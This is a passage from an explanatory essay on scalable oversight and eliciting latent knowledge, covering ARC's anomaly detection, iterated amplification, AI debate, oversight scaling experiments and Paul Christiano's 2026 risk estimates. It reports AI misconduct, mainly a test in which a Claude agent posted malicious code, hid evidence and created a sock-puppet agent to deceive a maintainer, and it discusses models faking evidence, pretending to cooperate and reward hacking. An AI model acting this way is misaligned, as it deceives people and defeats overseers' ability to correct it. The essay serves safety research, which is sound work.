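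Canavan and colleagues found the same weakness with statements by politicians. When they asked whether the statements were true, nearly every method sorted them more by political leaning than by accuracy. Combining methods helped in some cases, but nothing worked reliably. They could see these failures because they had the right answers. Someone using the same methods to look for crimes that people can't detect might see no sign of failure until the damage was done. The study didn't cover every method or the largest models, but it suggests that the blog-post result was a favourable case.

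A different approach tells the model how reliable its feedback is. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model one-digit sums with a user's proposed answers and asked whether each answer was right. Correctly rejecting an answer earned 1 point. Wrongly accepting one earned 0.5 to 1.5 points, depending on how easily the imagined evaluator was swayed, which a label in the prompt stated. After training, the researchers used a label for an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, which the model had never encountered. False agreement averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% after the same training without labels.

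The average combines six training runs that worked well with three that failed to remove the model's tendency to agree. The developers also knew exactly how unreliable each evaluator was, and anyone could have checked the sums. In the SmartVault, people don't know when they are wrong, so they couldn't write accurate labels for the cases that matter most.

### The search for explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has looked for a solution that does not depend on how training happens to generalise. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano set out an earlier plan for solving ELK. Researchers would define mathematically what counts as an explanation, find explanations for a model's important behaviours, and check whether each new instance of a behaviour happens for the usual reason. For example, in training, the footage shows a diamond because there is a diamond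 in the room. If a new plan leads to the same footage for another reason, the system would raise an alarm, even though no person could see anything wrong. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. Christiano thought the main technical risk was in finding the explanations.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, explained in May 2025 why he had come to doubt the plan. Some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and any explanation of the model has to take that as given. But if an explanation can also take as given that the model behaves well when asked, it gives no protection against a model that is pretending. Matolcsi knew of no satisfactory way to allow the first assumption and rule out the second. He saw a similar danger in explaining behaviour by goals. The explanation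 "the AI is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond" fits the footage equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the feed.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's position had changed. ARC now hopes to explain everything that happens within a purely computational system and to accept plain facts only about the data that come from outside it. A fact such as "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favours simple facts would not adopt it. He acknowledged that this makes the programme look much more ambitious, and that ARC still has to show that it can explain trained networks at all.

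Progress so far is mostly on networks with random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes an algorithm that estimates a simple kind of network's average output from its weights, more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs. If such methods worked on trained models, developers could estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic without waiting for it to happen. But training puts structure into a network, and the ARC researcher who wrote the account says the group doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to describe that structure to an estimator. Anomaly detection, the part closest to the original diamond problem, is "mostly on the back burner", and he could not say how it would work.

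Christiano has since returned to ARC as executive director. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before broadly superhuman AI, and described ARC's work as the most promising single backup. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but more likely than not that finding the explanation is much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

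## How amplified oversight could bound the problem

Christiano's older answer to Part I is to have AI help people judge an AI system's work when it would be too hard for them to judge alone. Researchers call this amplified or scalable oversight, and it does not require anyone to explain how a network works internally. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists several versions, including AI critics, debates between AI systems, and iterated amplification, which Christiano developed at OpenAI.

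On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano described the choice people face without such help. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject whatever they don't understand and permanently give up many of the things AI could do for them.

### What a bound would be

A simple inequality illustrates what good oversight would achieve. Let V(a) be the true value of an action a, and S(a) the overseer's score for it. Suppose the score is never wrong by more than e for any action the model can find. Let a* be the best of these actions and b the one with the highest score. Then:

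- V(b) ≥ S(b) − e, because the score of b is wrong by at most e.
- S(b) ≥ S(a*), because b has the highest score.
- S(a*) ≥ V(a*) − e, because the score of a* is wrong by at most e.

Together these give V(b) ≥ V(a*) − 2e, so the chosen action is at most 2e worse than the best one. On a scale of 0 to 100 with e = 3, the best action might be worth 80 and score 77, while another is worth 74 and also scores 77. A model that picks the second action loses 6 points, which is the largest possible loss when e = 3.

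The guarantee depends on e, the overseer's largest error on any action the model can find, not on the average error. Suppose the overseer is accurate to within 3 points on the thousand plans that a weak model can find. A stronger model finds a million plans, including one that is worth 10 but whose fake evidence is so convincing that the overseer scores it 100. The stronger model picks that plan. The average error has hardly changed, but e is now 90 and the bound guarantees nothing. Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation curve shows a similar failure with a fixed reward model. Amplified oversight tries to keep e small by making the overseer stronger as the search gets stronger.

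### Iterated amplification, round by round

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to do this by repeating the following steps.

1. A person, H, takes a question and breaks it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current model, X, answer the smaller questions.
3. H combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
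4. Developers train X to give that answer directly.
5. H starts again with the improved X and can now handle harder questions.

H working with several copies of X should always do a little better than X alone, so X always has something to learn. Nobody has to supply an external measure of success, because H's choices about how to split questions and combine answers determine what counts as a good answer.

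In one of their test tasks, a rule sends each of 64 items to another position in the list, and the question is where an item ends up after, say, 45 applications. H can look up the result of a single application, and splits longer questions roughly in half.

| Round | Applications X learns to handle | Example | How H finds the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–3 | 2 | Looks up the rule twice |
| 2 | 4–7 | 5 | Asks X for 2, then 2 more, and looks up 1 |
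| 3 | 8–15 | 11 | Asks X for 5, then 5 more, and looks up 1 |
| 4 | 16–31 | 22 | Asks X for 11, then 11 more |
| 5 | 32–63 | 45 | Asks X for 22, then 22 more, and looks up 1 |

In practice the rounds overlap. X begins by answering at random, which does no harm because H can manage two or three applications without X's help. By the end, X answers the hardest questions directly, although H never worked through 45 applications one by one.

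Mistakes can build up. If X is right about 22 applications 99% of the time, H's answer for 45 will be right only about 98% of the time, and X then learns from that answer.

Christiano and colleagues tried five tasks of this kind. X learned them almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed 7,000 examples of how to split questions for the task above, and at most 24,000 for any task, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. However, a short program stood in for H throughout. The experiment shows that this kind of training can be stable, but it didn't test whether people can split up the problems they care about.

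Their example of such a problem is choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. Data on how well a design worked would take ten years to arrive. H could instead ask copies of X to compare costs, look for risks and work out which groups of passengers each design serves badly. H would then weigh the answers, which takes value judgments as well as facts, and the hope is that X learns to make those judgments too.

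### A planner and a supervisor in one model

In December 2022 Christiano described a different version to Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, in which a single neural network has two outputs. One output, the planning AI, proposes actions, and the other, the supervising AI, answers people's questions about their effects. If someone asks how turning on a machine will affect the temperature of a room, the supervising AI might give a 30% chance that the temperature falls and a 70% chance that it stays the same.

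People use the supervising AI's answers to judge the consequences of a plan, and their judgment is the planning AI's reward. They also question the supervising AI about its answers, compare those answers with alternatives, and reward it for the ones that seem accurate. The plans and the answers draw on the same data, and developers train the shared parts of the network to produce both.

Alfour imagined a supervising AI that can evaluate plans up to a day ahead. The planning AI then learns to plan years ahead and proposes something disastrous, which the supervising AI and the people approve. Christiano asked how the planning AI could have learned this without having carried out such plans. He expected that whatever the mechanism was, it would also help the supervising AI. Alfour suggested that a model might search the internet for ways to learn, try ten and find one that works. Christiano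 replied that the supervising AI could use the same discovery to understand the plans.

This is a good answer to the worry that the supervising AI will know too little, but it doesn't show that the AI will report what it knows. Christiano argued that training can always produce a supervising AI that reports the planning AI's beliefs, and will produce a different one only if it scores better. But a human simulator does score better whenever people are wrong. This is the ELK problem, which Christiano told Alfour was the focus of his research.

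He also distinguished two ways the scheme could fail. The evaluations might not be good enough, or training might produce a model that only pretends to cooperate, as in Part II. AI assistance is meant to fix only the first problem. The inequality above doesn't cover the second either, since it applies only to a model that keeps choosing the highest-scoring actions.

Alfour still worried that the planning AI would become part of a larger system of tools and other AI that nobody had aligned. Christiano agreed that methods such as RLHF and interpretability wouldn't help much with that. He thought AI systems would be much better than people at solving this problem by the time it became severe, so the priority was to align the first systems people build.

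### What the scheme needs

Oversight of this kind works only if people can split hard tasks into easier ones. Christiano and colleagues thought this requirement was easier to meet than it sounds. Several copies of X need to do only slightly better than one, and they can work one after another. They also don't have the conflicting interests that make human organisations difficult to run, and human organisations often outperform individuals despite those conflicts.

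The helpers also have to stay aligned from one round to the next, since each model learns from the one before. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which a person, assisted by the current model, also inspects that model during training as the target it imitates changes. This helps only if the model is still trustworthy when it assists with the inspection.

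Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superhuman AI, challenged both assumptions in 2018. He doubted that many copies, each thinking briefly about a small piece of a problem, could add up to the understanding that one mind builds over years. He also doubted that training a model to imitate good behaviour would reproduce that behaviour and nothing else. A small unwanted difference might be harmless in one copy but dangerous once many copies work together and train their successor. The 2018 experiments don't resolve these doubts, because their tasks could be split up perfectly and there was no harmful behaviour for X to pick up.

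Finally, the overseer needs access to what the model knows. In the transport example, X might have noticed that a design will fail in a flood. Splitting the question into parts won't help if none of the copies mentions this flaw.

Some readers of Christiano's 2019 post thought people would use AI to correct AI without any special scheme. Rohin Shah somewhat expected Part I to be solved by default. He read it as assuming that human reasoning would stay as powerful as it is now, but he thought people would naturally use capable AI to improve their reasoning. Carl Shulman likewise expected people to use fairly well aligned AI to build better aligned AI.

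Another commenter, SoerenMind, replied to Shulman that somewhat aligned systems may aim at the wrong thing when people ask them to solve alignment. That matters less if people can check the solutions, but then supervising AI would have been fairly easy anyway. SoerenMind granted that if each system could make a better aligned successor, iterated amplification would probably work too. People would then need only a first system that was somewhat smarter than them and somewhat aligned. SoerenMind called this plausible but a big assumption. I think the reply is right about where the difficulty lies, because AI can improve human reasoning a great deal and still leave people unable to check the advice that matters most.

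### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is another way to help people check such advice. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may only need to settle one small point of disagreement.

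Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious failure of this method in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains that a dishonest debater can split an easy question into many hard claims. The honest debater may know that one of them is false and still be unable to find it. If an argument has 100 plausible steps and one is wrong, the honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and a judge who checks a few steps will probably miss it.

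The 2025 paper changes what the honest side has to do. One debater, the prover, splits the question into claims, and the other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim to debate further and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. This lets the estimator cast doubt on a conclusion without finding the flaw. In the example, it can give each step a 99% chance of being right, which leaves the whole argument with only about a 37% chance of being sound if the steps are independent.

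An honest argument with 100 necessary steps would look just as doubtful, so the result needs an assumption called stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the claims must not change the conclusion much. Under this assumption, according to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one. If stability fails, an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument, but an honest prover may fail to establish a true one. People would avoid bad advice but also reject some good advice, which brings back part of the particle accelerator problem.

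*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that debaters can follow the rules of the task honestly and still disclose information they shouldn't in what they write, so honesty in a debate doesn't rule out every hidden aim either.

### How oversight holds up as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to measure what happens as a model becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent, and fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player rated 400 points above another should win 10 games out of 11.

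They used those lines to estimate how well a chain of overseers would do. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. The table gives their estimates for a final opponent 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
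| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge can be right half the time by guessing. A chain of judges is right barely more than half the time on these estimates, and success falls further as the gap widens.

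The trends with increasing capability are a little more hopeful. On the main set of debate questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the coding game, the attackers improved faster than the overseers, but mainly because they wrote more sabotage that worked, and they did not get better at hiding it.

Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive rather than training them to, and they calculated the results for chains from single games without running a full chain. The figures are therefore rough. None of the games tested what happens when developers train a model against the overseer's judgment for a long time, which Christiano expects to cause the trouble.

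Debate seems to help people judge more accurately. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. The groups were arranged so that about half the participants began with a mistaken view of the topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, participants chose correctly 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. When a single AI argued for one answer, as in ordinary RLHF, accuracy didn't improve. Weighted voting among several judges produced a larger gain, from 45.8% to 65.3%, but this still left about a third of the judgments wrong on questions with only two possible answers.

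Debate had mixed results with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. This matters because people can't judge every training example, so developers will want AI to judge most of them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests when debate will help such a judge. On code and logic problems, debate improved on a single adviser in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. One round of criticism gave most of the benefit. But a program can verify the answers to these problems, so they are among the easiest cases for oversight.

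There is less evidence about training on debates. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which such training reduced reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. In another experiment, training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Irving, who first proposed the debate method with Christiano, is also cautious. According to Tom Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview, he thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as AI goes from human-level to superhuman.

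### Christiano's view in late 2026

Christiano is less optimistic than he was in 2019. In his September 2026 statement on joining the OpenAI board, he estimated the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He called these estimates subjective and said the industry was not on track to bring the risk down to an acceptable level.

Part of his reasoning goes back to the 2019 argument. Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which may lead the agents to undermine human control in pursuit of goals that merely correlate with reward. He thinks recent incidents show that this risk is more than theoretical. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports one that he described in Toronto that November. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer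 obstructed it, the agent hid evidence and created a second agent, which posed as a user to persuade the maintainer that the code was reasonable.

Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Christiano the same month (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He said the risk of a takeover in that time was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go full speed ahead without precautions that would slow them down.

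According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out how to align their successors while progress is accelerating. SoerenMind's objection applies here too, because people would need a way to tell whether such a solution was sound.

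Christiano wants laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, a developer that saw its models going wrong could not safely slow down, because someone else might steal the technology and continue. He also doubts that developers' risk assessment is mature enough to catch such problems in time.
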